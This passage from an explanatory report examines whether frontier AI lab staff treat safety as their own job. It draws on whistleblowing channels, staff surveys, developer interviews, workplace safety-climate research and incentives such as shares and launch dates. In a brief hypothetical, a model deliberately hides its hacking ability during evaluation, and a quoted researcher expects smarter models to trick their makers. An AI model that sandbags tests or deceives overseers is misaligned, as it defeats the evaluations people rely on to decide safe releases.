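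The effect on other staff doesn't depend on which account is true. An employee who can't tell what the three did wrong will probably avoid anything similar, including authorised conversations with auditors. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI could reduce that fear, without revealing anything about the three cases, by adopting the clear rules he wants on contact with auditors.

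In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to make sure people can still monitor its models, and to protect open discussion between its staff and other safety researchers, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI agreed that monitoring needs an industry-wide commitment and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

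OpenAI had done something similar in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

### Reporting channels

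A formal reporting channel gives staff something to try before they resign or go public. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked companies to describe their reporting channels, and four frontier labs answered. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, declined to answer the whistleblowing questions, and the published answers include none from Meta.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
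|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the policy? | Yes | No, but it expected to share more | Its code of conduct is public, but several related policies are internal | No |
| Does it cover safety concerns that break no specific rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only breaches of law and regulation |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified |
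| Does it protect reports made outside the company? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only reports to a regulator |
| Are there deadlines for a response? | None | No answer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, outcome in 90 | None |
| Can staff agreements limit public warnings about safety? | Yes | No | Yes | No answer |

These are the companies' own answers, and outsiders could check few of them. OpenAI also seems to have overstated its protection for outside reports. It claimed the broadest level, described in the survey as covering reports to groups such as regulators and accredited journalists, but in its explanatory note it mentioned only agencies that enforce laws or regulations. All four companies said the people who handle reports could investigate senior managers without asking permission. Some answers may be out of date because the companies gave them before SB 53's rules on reporting channels took effect.

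In 2025, some current and former lab staff told campaigners for more open policies that they didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected that making a report would lead to subtle disadvantages at work, though not to dismissal. The campaigners chose which remarks to publish and gave no numbers, so these comments don't show how common the problem is. Companies could easily help by explaining the system to all staff before anyone needs it.

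### The launch, as a personal duty

In the launch example, the engineer has a duty to ask about the odd hacking score because they saw it and understood that it makes no sense. They would have the same duty if the company had told server engineers to leave test results alone.

The engineer should be honest about the limits of what they know. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells engineers to work only within their competence, and someone who runs servers isn't competent to declare the model dangerous. The engineer need only write that the new model scored below the weaker one and ask whether anybody knows why.

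If the head of evaluations replies "Known issue, go ahead", the Challenger case suggests that the engineer should ask for the reason and make sure the executive who approves the launch knows the question is still open. Like Boisjoly, the engineer can't put a number on the risk and shouldn't have to, because the evaluators need to show that their test worked. If someone at the final meeting asks for objections, the engineer has to speak, even after raising the point twice.

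If nobody gives a reason, the engineer can use the reporting channel, though a company that takes 90 days to resolve a report won't resolve this one in two days. Refusing to start the servers might get an executive's attention, but a colleague could probably start them instead. People who share this view could reasonably disagree about whether such thin evidence justifies a refusal. The evidence doesn't justify resigning or calling a journalist, because the most likely explanation is still a broken test.

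The answer changes if the engineer learns that the evaluators believe the model deliberately hid its hacking ability, and that executives intend to release it anyway. The engineer must then refuse to help and, if the executives won't reconsider, tell an outside authority, even if the engineer loses their job for it.

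## What lab staff say about their own responsibility

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of frontier lab staff on whether they see safety as part of their job. The evidence consists of remarks by a few insiders, polls of much broader groups, and interviews with people who build AI at other companies.

Most of the evidence doesn't settle whether staff see safety as part of their own job, because it comes from slightly different questions. Researchers and journalists have asked people in AI how dangerous the technology is, whether safety deserves more attention, and whether they have kept quiet about a problem. An engineer may find talk of extinction silly and still regard careful testing as part of the job, while a colleague who worries about extinction may think the safety team should deal with it.

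### "Just a job" at OpenAI

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described his colleagues' attitudes in a public online discussion about how AI companies behave. One reader took him to mean that most staff don't take their leaders' warnings about extinction seriously, and asked whether a taboo stopped them from discussing it. Gao replied that a taboo wasn't needed to explain this. He said leaders find it very hard to make employees believe particular things, and he doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. "For most people in the world, their job is just a job," he wrote. He said they care about pay, enjoyable work, pleasant colleagues and their families, and most have no firm beliefs about where the work is heading.

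He added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. When a company doubles in a year, at least half of its staff have been there less than a year. He said that people from Google and Amazon bring those companies' cultures with them and cluster with others from the same place. So even if OpenAI's early staff agreed about safety, newcomers would soon have outnumbered them.

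The views of current staff also depend on who joins and who stays. According to Leo Gao, many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a great deal often leave, largely because of the stress. He thought most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. Writing before the dismissals of October 2026, he knew of only one person whom the company had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs.

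His own testimony has similar limits. After several years at the company, he can credibly report that these attitudes exist, but nobody can observe thousands of colleagues, and he offered his view as a guess. He was also writing for readers who follow AI risk closely, and they may see an ordinary amount of concern as indifference.

Even if he is right about most of his colleagues, they may still regard safety work as part of their job. A bus driver who never thinks about road deaths will still check the brakes if that is how every shift starts. His account is a reason not to rely on staff acting out of conviction. That is a problem for people who believe each engineer has a personal duty, but much less of one for a lab that assigns safety tasks explicitly and gives people time to do them.

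### Anonymous sources in 2024 and 2026

The news site Axios heard from much more worried people for *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). Its more than two dozen sources said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. One researcher expected that models smarter than their makers would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many of the safety methods staff had relied on.

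These sources mostly talked about what their leaders would decide. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is close to saying the company is responsible, though employees who take such fears to a reporter also seem to feel some duty themselves. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said its responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. It said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

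The sources aren't a representative sample of lab staff. Some worked outside the two companies, and the rest thought speaking to a journalist was worth the risk, which contented engineers have little reason to take. Two dozen people can reliably establish that a debate is going on, especially when neither company denies it, but "many employees" could mean fifty people or half the research staff.

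An earlier set of interviews had the same problem, because people who thought their lab was doing fine had less reason to come forward. In 2024 Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Jeremie Harris, its chief executive and one of the interviewers, more or less acknowledged the problem when he said the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*).

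One staff member complained of a lax approach to safety at their lab, which they attributed to a wish not to slow the work. Another thought their lab had inadequate measures to contain an AGI that it expected to build soon. According to the Gladstone report, many technical staff privately judged their lab's security too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing its secrets. Harris told Perrigo that many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. They clearly thought the problems were their business. It is unclear from the excerpts how many had first told a manager, which would be better evidence of what they thought their job included.

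The anonymous accounts and Leo Gao's comments could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. A lab with several thousand employees can have a few hundred who are frightened and many more who rarely think about the subject. Opinions may also have shifted after Gao wrote, because his comments came before the Hugging Face incident and the Pacing the Frontier statement.

### Two surveys about keeping quiet

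*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on an October 2026 poll by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. Of the "AI workers" who answered, 82% said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% a fear of losing shares. The poll also found that 72% would support a memorandum to pause AI capability, and that nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do.

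The headline figure covers more than safety because the question included concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy". Someone who doubted a sales demonstration and said nothing counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a model that could help make a weapon. The question also had no time limit, and most people who have worked anywhere for ten years can remember a meeting in which they kept a concern to themselves.

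The term "AI worker" is an even bigger problem. It could describe anyone from a researcher training a frontier model to a developer adding a chatbot to a shop's website, and there are vastly more of the second kind. Lab staff will make up very little of a poll's result unless the pollster recruits from the labs, checks who people are and reports their answers separately. The headline figures don't separate lab staff from everyone else. A marketing agency also benefits from press coverage, and alarming numbers get more of it.

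Even if the 82% figure were correct for frontier labs, it would be poor evidence that staff think safety is outside their role. Someone who says they kept quiet out of fear is admitting that they had something to say, and probably that they should have said it. The remedy would be to make speaking up less dangerous, and telling these people that safety is part of their job would add little.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works for better protection of AI employees, has designed a survey that fits this question much better. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The survey covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI says it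 will publish a report but won't rank companies.

Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, so AIWI has to check indirectly that they work at a lab. It looks at how each person reached the survey, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and this contradiction might deter cautious employees from taking part.

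Verified answers could still mislead, because people choose whether to respond. In a lab with 1,000 technical staff, 200 might think raising safety concerns is part of their job. If a tenth of those 200 answer the survey, but only one in fifty of the other 800 do, there will be 20 responses from the first group and 16 from the second. About 56% of respondents would then hold a belief that only 20% of staff hold. A whistleblowing charity's survey is likely to have this kind of imbalance, however careful its methods. Its results will probably be more useful for learning which obstacles staff face than for estimating how many staff face them. The survey is also about raising concerns, so it would reveal little about whether an engineer feels responsible for the quality of an evaluation or the contents of a dataset.

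### What AI researchers want from their field

Surveys of academic and industrial researchers have better samples, but the samples are not of lab staff. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) wrote to 3,030 people with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey in autumn 2019. Of those who answered, 68% wanted AI safety to be a higher priority than it was then, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016.

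Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the definition of safety research may explain this large increase over three years. The 2016 survey defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving what AI can do, and its examples included long-term threats to human existence. The 2019 survey described safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Few engineers would object to that, and some would call it ordinary engineering. The 2019 respondents were also more likely to work at universities than the people who didn't reply, and they could want safety research to get more attention without committing to do it themselves.

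In a question closer to personal responsibility, the researchers asked people who opposed AI work on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Three quarters of them said they would avoid the project, and a majority said they would raise it with a superior. Among all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Respondents risked nothing by answering a hypothetical question, and academics may never face the choice. But the results suggest that many researchers think they keep some responsibility for what their employer builds, at least when its use is as clear as a weapon's.

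AI researchers think less about extinction than the public debate might suggest. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes what nearly 4,000 of them wrote about their worries. Most wrote about everyday problems with how people use AI, such as deliberate misuse by criminals or members of the public, which made up 10.6% of the concerns. These researchers weren't lab staff either, but their answers make Leo Gao's impression of his colleagues less surprising.

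Ignorance may be part of the reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, including graduate students and published authors. Many were unfamiliar with the core ideas in AI safety, and those who knew the least were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If knowledge causes concern, a lab could change attitudes by giving staff safety research to read. But concern could easily be what leads people to read about safety in the first place. Ignorance also wouldn't explain the views of people who have read the arguments and found them weak.

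One survey of expert opinion included frontier lab employees, but it wasn't about their own role. For GovAI's *New Survey*, 51 of the 92 leading experts invited from labs, universities and civil society rated 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. They broadly agreed on many safety practices. But a researcher can strongly agree that labs should test their models for dangerous abilities without intending to run the tests themselves.

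### Passing responsibility along

The closest interview evidence comes from developers at companies other than frontier labs. It is still relevant because the labs hire from the same pool. If Leo Gao is right that new hires bring habits from their old employers, the labs already have habits from ordinary software companies.

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies, including a healthcare software firm with fewer than 25 employees and a vehicle maker with more than 25,000. All six said it was useful for their organisation to consider ethics, but that their development practices did not include this.

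Each developer could describe some plan for what to do if the system behaved unpredictably, even if one plan amounted to reacting and apologising, and five of the six talked about harm their systems might cause. But after taking precautions they saw as reasonable, they left the main responsibility with the user. A doctor, for example, was expected to think critically about the software's suggestions. They also thought users had little need to see how the systems worked. An executive at a company serving paper mills said that workers on the factory floor didn't know what happened inside the system and didn't really need to. Vakkuri and colleagues point out the tension in expecting people to judge a machine's advice without understanding the machine.

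Staff at a frontier lab can leave users responsible for catching everyday errors by telling them to check a chatbot's answers. This doesn't work for the dangers that the labs' safety policies cover, because a user who is trying to build a weapon won't help prevent it.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, report on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals. The lead researcher recruited them from the attendee lists of online LinkedIn events and held the interviews in 2021 and 2023. About half the participants lived in the United States, and their jobs ranged from data scientist to lawyer. When discussing who was responsible for AI's effects on society, they most often blamed the data, while others blamed the technology's users. Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, thought that people had built so many layers on top of one another that "no one has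 full accountability or understanding of the whole process".

Participants passed decisions, as well as blame, to others. When asked who should choose between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness, they consistently named other people and institutions. Diana, a manager, expected companies to hire outsiders to make such choices. Marco held a senior job in AI policy but saw his role as giving information to the people who would decide.

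These were volunteers with an interest in networking, and one researcher coded all the interviews, so the study can't show how common each answer is. But Simon's layers describe a frontier model well. Data contractors, training teams, evaluators and product engineers all work on the model before a customer builds something else on top of it. A safety team can become one more group to pass a problem to, as the ethics teams did in the interviews by Ali and colleagues.

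Responsibility can also pass from the people who build software on a model back to those who trained it. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 developers who build on models trained by others, surveyed 86 more and compared the answers with 874 reported AI incidents. The developers generally knew a lot about how AI could fail but often did too little about it, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. They wanted clearer rules and better documentation from the people who make the models, and one way they dealt with risk was to rely on outside parties. So the company that trains a model may expect its customers to test their own products, while the customers assume that the company has already tested the model.

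### What developers mean by safety

Gao and colleagues opened each interview by asking what the developer thought about "AI safety", without defining the term. The answers concerned ordinary product faults. One developer talked about replies that were offensive or broke local laws. Another was mainly concerned with privacy and with hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. A third listed stolen data, racist output and serious bugs in code copied from a chatbot.

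Developers may still think about larger dangers. The interviewers wanted to study immediate technical harm, and they steered the conversation back when someone brought up superintelligence replacing humans. They contacted 667 people through Hugging Face to get 13 interviews, then added five from their own network and discarded two. For the survey, they recruited 130 people from an online panel and rejected 42, about a third, for lacking experience or describing their projects unconvincingly, which is a reason to be wary of quick polls of "AI workers".

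The narrow meaning of safety probably does apply to some jobs at frontier labs. An engineer who improves a chat product does much the same work as the people in this study, and may sincerely say that safety is a large part of it while thinking only of false or offensive answers. The narrow meaning is less likely to apply to people who train the largest models, at least at OpenAI, where security alarms now page research teams directly. A future survey of lab staff would therefore need questions about particular tasks, such as following up a strange result in another team's evaluation, because asking whether safety is part of their job would reveal little.

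### Developers who say the duty is theirs

Some developers reject this shifting of responsibility. Manish, whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed, said that he and his peers couldn't "blindly close our eyes" and blame bad results on bad data. Divya first said that responsibility didn't lie with any specific group, then decided that only developers who understood how the data reached the model could get rid of its bias. Her argument resembles the one for a professional duty, which also starts from what insiders know.

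Erik went further when a government offered his company a project to automate decisions about university scholarships. He blocked the project and tried to persuade the officials that it was a bad idea. Most engineers at a frontier lab don't have the authority to block a project.

In the study by Vakkuri and colleagues, the healthcare developer felt directly responsible for the well-being of some of the system's users, and so took responsibility more personally than the other five. If this feeling comes from having a visible victim, it should be weaker at a frontier lab, where the worst harms are hypothetical and the victims could be anyone. It may be stronger among staff who test whether models will help with biological weapons and have seen what a dangerous answer looks like.

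The same developer also said that strict medical regulations made the team think less about ethics, because the rules had already settled most questions. Vakkuri and colleagues still concluded that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and makes them more aware of them. Both effects seem possible at a frontier lab, where a danger threshold makes staff check a score but gives them no reason to question a passing one.

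The engineer in the launch example might have joined the lab eight months ago from a large online retailer, where safety meant protecting customers' data and keeping offensive products off the site. This person might see a low score on a hacking test as good news rather than a safety problem, because the new model seems less dangerous than the old one. The evaluation team could prevent this misunderstanding by asking all staff to report scores that are strangely low as well as those that are strangely high. This would work even with an engineer who sees the work as just a job.

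## How incentives and leaders' signals shape what staff do

An engineer who sees the work as just a job still needs to know what the company counts as doing it well. Job descriptions and published policies cover only part of this. If someone delayed the last launch over a strange test result, their colleagues will remember whether the research lead thanked them or complained, and that will affect what those colleagues do with the next strange result.

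The best evidence on this comes from factories, warehouses and similar workplaces, which psychologists have studied for decades. The evidence from AI labs is mostly press reports and testimony.

### What workers infer from their managers

Safety climate, workers' shared sense of how much priority their leaders give to safety, goes back to a 1980 paper by the psychologist Dov Zohar. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) explain that workers have to infer this priority because most companies, perhaps all, have a policy that puts safety first, so workers learn almost nothing from reading it. Workers watch most closely what happens when safety conflicts with speed or cost. If leaders usually choose production, workers conclude that the company rewards production, and they behave accordingly. Zohar and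 Luria (2005) also distinguish the policies managers formally declare from those they put into practice.

Zohar (2019) gives examples of what workers want to know, such as whether someone who met a deadline but broke some safety rules got a reward, and whether the production manager ignores shortcuts that save money. Zohar treats workers as choosing the better-rewarded option, so a shortcut is rational whenever its expected benefit is higher than that of working safely.

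Suppose the engineer in the launch example thinks that shipping on time is worth 10 points towards a promotion. Following up the odd hacking score earns 1 point but brings a 30% chance of missing the date, so it is worth 0.7 × 10 + 1 = 8 points, while saying nothing is worth 10. The engineer will follow up only if a clear conscience is worth more than 2 points. If managers never penalise a justified delay, following up is worth 11 points, which is more than saying nothing even without counting conscience. Staff don't calculate this explicitly, but they do notice which colleagues get promoted.

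A safety climate also depends on workers agreeing about what they have seen. In *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, Zohar and Luria studied supervisors' habitual responses to familiar situations. Groups had a better safety climate when their supervisor usually put safety first. The simplicity of the supervisor's habits and their variation between situations predicted how much group members agreed. A research lead who delays one launch over a strange result but approves the next despite another will probably leave the team unsure what to do about a third.

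### Climate and accidents

Zohar and Polachek cite four meta-analyses from 2009 to 2011, each pooling the results of many earlier studies, and say that safety climate predicts safe behaviour and injuries at least as well as any other known indicator, including unguarded physical hazards. The link is still moderate. In the factory they studied, the correlation between workers' climate scores and outside auditors' safety ratings was about 0.3 at the start, so the scores accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

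Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, wrote that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show a link between safety climate and actual safety performance. The later meta-analyses have largely resolved this difficulty, but Beus et al. (2019) point out that many questionnaires include items that don't fit the definition of safety climate. It is therefore unclear whether different researchers are measuring the same thing, and pooling their results can't fix that.

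The direction of causation is also uncertain, because workers who have seen few injuries have good reason to think that their managers care about safety. One of the four meta-analyses, from 2010, found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries.

### An experiment with 26 supervisors

Zohar and Polachek addressed the problem of cause with an experiment on 364 workers in 26 teams at a heavy manufacturing company. They randomly chose 13 of the supervisors to receive feedback. Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked about their most recent conversation with their supervisor, including how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to him. Each supervisor in the feedback group saw his team's average answers as a bar chart in two private sessions, six weeks apart, and set himself goals. The graduate students who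 ran the sessions had about an hour's training and didn't suggest any goals.

| Average score | Feedback teams, before | Feedback teams, after | Other teams, before | Other teams, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Safe behaviour, as workers reported it (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.64 |
| Auditors' safety rating (1 to 10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

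The auditors' ratings are the most convincing result, because the auditors came from outside the company and didn't know which teams had received feedback. But all 26 teams worked for one company, and one supervisor who was about to retire refused the feedback and had to swap groups. The final measurements came only six to eight weeks after the feedback ended, so the effect may have faded later. The audits covered hazards, and nobody reported whether injuries fell. Still, the intervention was cheap, and the study is much better evidence of cause than a survey.

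The experiment changed what direct supervisors said in ordinary conversations, but not the company's formal safety policy. Zohar and Polachek think supervisors should discuss safety and production together, rather than talk at length about output and then remind everyone to work safely. At a lab, the research lead might say, "Have the servers ready by Friday, and if any test result looks odd, tell me, because Friday can move." An engineer would learn more from that than from a chief executive's essay about catastrophic risk.

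### When workers count safety as part of the job

Good relations with a manager aren't enough to make people count safety as part of their job. Hofmann, Morgeson and Gerras (2003), in *Climate as a moderator of the relationship between leader-member exchange*, started from the idea that workers whose leader treats them well want to give something back. One way is to take on more than the job requires, and what they take on should depend on what the leader seems to value.

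The researchers measured the quality of each worker's relationship with the leader, the work group's safety climate, and how much seemingly voluntary safety work the worker considered part of the job. Such work includes helping a colleague work safely or speaking up about a hazard. Workers who got on well with their leader considered more of this work part of the job than others did, but only in groups with a more positive safety climate. Workers who considered more of it part of the job also did more of it.

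If the same pattern holds at AI labs, staff under a popular research lead who cares mainly about benchmark scores will do a lot of extra work to raise them. But the study measured associations, and workers who already saw safety as their job may have got on better with safety-minded leaders.

Related studies fit this picture but add little certainty. *Safety-related behavior as a social exchange* (Hofmann and Morgeson, 1999) studied 49 pairs of supervisors and group leaders and found that better relationships went with more communication about safety, stronger commitment to it and fewer accidents. *In-Role Perceptions Buffer the Negative Impact of Low LMX on Helping* (Van Dyne, Kamdar and Joireman, 2008) reported two field studies of helping and speaking up. Good relations with a leader did more to encourage speaking up among people who saw it as part of their job. People who saw helping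 as part of their job were also less likely to stop helping when relations were poor. This is a practical reason for writing such duties down, since a lab can't guarantee that every engineer will have a good relationship with their manager.

Mariani, Curcuruto and colleagues (2017), in *Can Leader–Member Exchange Contribute to Safety Performance in An Italian Warehouse?*, surveyed 133 workers, about three quarters of the warehouse's staff. Safety climate correlated at 0.34 with voluntary participation in safety but only 0.13 with following the rules. The company sent patrols round the warehouse to catch violations, which may explain the difference. People tend to follow a rule when someone is checking, but they have more choice about whether to mention something strange that no rule covers. All the answers came from one questionnaire, so a worker's good mood could have raised several scores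 at once.

### Product managers and generative AI

Product managers at technology companies set a team's priorities and bring its product to launch. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them in the United States for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They also surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, recruited through Prolific, a paid research platform. Respondents reported which of eight responsible practices they had adopted, such as protecting private data, testing for bias or attacking a system to find its flaws. They also reported whether their organisation had committed leaders, stated principles, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives.

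After controlling for company size and industry, Smith and colleagues found that leadership commitment was associated with each of the eight practices, with odds ratios between 1.94 and 4.42. They describe these as increases in likelihood, but odds ratios exaggerate the change in likelihood when a practice is fairly common. For example, if 25% of people without committed leaders audit their AI tools, their odds are one to three. Multiplying those odds by 4.42 gives a probability of about 60%, which is 2.4 times the original share and still a large difference.

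The survey can't establish that committed leaders encourage these practices, though they may well do so. Each respondent described both the leaders and their own behaviour from memory, at a single point in time. People who have just taken a training course in responsible AI are more likely to have heard what the leaders say about it. Careful people may also choose careful employers, and a company worried about lawsuits may both appoint committed leaders and order audits. Having a policy was associated with 14.44 times the odds of adversarial testing, the largest figure in the study, but Smith and colleagues suggest that companies may introduce the two together as part of one strategy.

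The sample also doesn't closely resemble the staff of a frontier lab. Only about half the respondents called themselves product managers, about a fifth worked in IT, and using a chatbot at work was enough to qualify. Google funded the research. The factory experiment is better evidence that leaders' signals can change behaviour, and the survey makes it more plausible that something similar happens with AI.

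In the interviews, product managers said they were not the decision-makers, although engineers and ethics staff often see them that way. They saw themselves as upholding standards set by more senior managers, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with the problem. One product manager, Arjun, said that leaders who set the right tone free everyone else "to say the thing they're worried about."

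### Promotion and recognition

Another product manager, Jae, described being unable to get a wanted promotion without shipping a product, because "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff." In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, though twice as many said they didn't know what responsible use meant. Incentives were linked to six of the eight practices, including audits, bias tests and adversarial tests, but had no clear link to protecting private data or documenting how a system works. One person can often do those two without asking for a budget.

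There is a similar complaint in testimony on frominside.ai, that frontier labs celebrate the people who build models more than those who urge caution. This is believable because a new model has a launch date and a list of contributors, whereas nobody can point to an accident that a cautious colleague prevented. But testimony can't show how much more often labs promote model builders. That would require comparing the careers of similarly experienced people in the two kinds of work, and only the labs have those records.

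Recognition is probably the easiest incentive for a lab to change. A research lead can publicly thank someone who reported a strange score, even if the cause was a broken test. If leads thank only people who turn out to be right, others will wait to report problems until they are sure.

### Shares and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It ended the day with a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Staff had been expecting to become rich. Fore reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Amodei was concerned about AI workers putting money before the mission. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* repeats an estimate that hundreds of employees would become millionaires,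 but notes that the company's filing doesn't disclose how many shares each person has. How much money staff end up with also depends on taxes and limits on when they can sell.

Owning shares gives an individual engineer only a weak reason to keep quiet about problems. By 28 November Anthropic's value had slipped towards $1 trillion. A fall all the way to that level would cost an employee with $5 million in shares about $2.2 million, but one engineer's question about a test result would not normally cause a noticeable fraction of that fall. Shares matter more for executives, who can delay a whole model. They may also make a team less willing to hear bad news while everyone is waiting for permission to sell.

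Wealth can also make people more independent. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. Someone who no longer needs the salary can also stay and object more freely. The worst result for safety would be for the most worried people to take the money and leave while the rest stayed for the next grant of shares.

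Anthropic tries to test for this when it hires. According to The Free Press Journal, interviewers ask candidates how they would react if Anthropic gave up on AI because of the dangers and its shares became worthless. It isn't a very good test, because anyone who wants the job can guess the preferred answer. But new staff learn from it, before their first day, that the company considers this outcome possible.

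Even before the listing, Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, according to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company now has more than 5,000 staff. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Five sources, at least three of whom had left, can't establish how thousands of current staff feel. Growth alone would also dilute a founding culture, so it's hard to say how much the prospect of a listing contributed.

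Critics expect shareholders to make this worse. In *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, Tangermann (2026) cites interviews by The Verge in which a former employee doubted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to protect the company's mission, had "any meaningful power". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must legally balance shareholders' interests with the public good. The Los Angeles Times points out that few such companies are publicly traded, and those that are tend to be far smaller, so there is little precedent.

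NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei said at the opening ceremony that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. He also promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models are safe before training and releasing them. He told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing to go perhaps 90 and spend the rest of its effort on building models properly.

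In Zohar's terms, these are declared priorities. Staff can compare them with what they see at work, where the signals are mixed. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. An employee could take this as proof that the company is speeding up regardless of what its chief executive says, or could believe his claim that it would otherwise be moving even faster. The signal would be much clearer if the company postponed a release for safety reasons just before reporting its quarterly results.

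### Launch dates, computing power and rivals

Launch dates put pressure on staff because everybody can see who caused a delay, whereas the harm from a problem someone lets through may come months later and never be traced back to them. Jack, a product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues, said that employees look at their formal targets and find only "growth, growth, growth and speed, speed, speed". Faster release cycles, such as those Mark Chen described at OpenAI, also give staff more occasions to see how their managers choose between safety and the schedule. A team that launches once a year may see one serious conflict between the two, while a team that launches every month may see a dozen. If managers keep putting the schedule first, the team with monthly launches will learn to expect it within a few months.

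Giving computing power to safety researchers is a more credible signal than a speech, because it leaves a lab with less for everything else. OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team was a strong signal, and the team's later difficulty in getting computing power was a strong signal of the opposite. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 commentary, argues that OpenAI couldn't keep the promise as investment and competition grew, and that a lab that needs something like $100 billion has to look normal to ordinary investors, whatever its staff believe. The commentary is an opinion about motives and offers no inside evidence. But staff who watched the episode could reasonably conclude that computing power set aside for safety lasts only until another team needs it. OpenAI's new monitoring is a better signal, because it takes computing power away from research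 every day.

Fear of rivals differs from the other incentives because it affects the people who care most about safety. Someone who believes that a less careful company will otherwise get ahead can come to see speed as a kind of safety work. Altman told employees that OpenAI would slow down only if its rivals did too, which nobody in the room could bring about. According to Interconnects, Anthropic said many times at its founding that it didn't want to contribute to an arms race. By 2024, many people thought Anthropic had the strongest publicly available model.

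The fear of falling behind competitors may be justified, and a lab that stopped for a year might well lose its influence. That fear is a much weaker reason to refuse a three-day delay to rerun a test, but staff who hear about the race at every meeting may apply it to small decisions as well as large ones.

### Microsoft's attempt to pay for security

Microsoft has tried to change incentives directly, though for computer security rather than AI safety. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft ran for senior American officials. The following spring, a US government review board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

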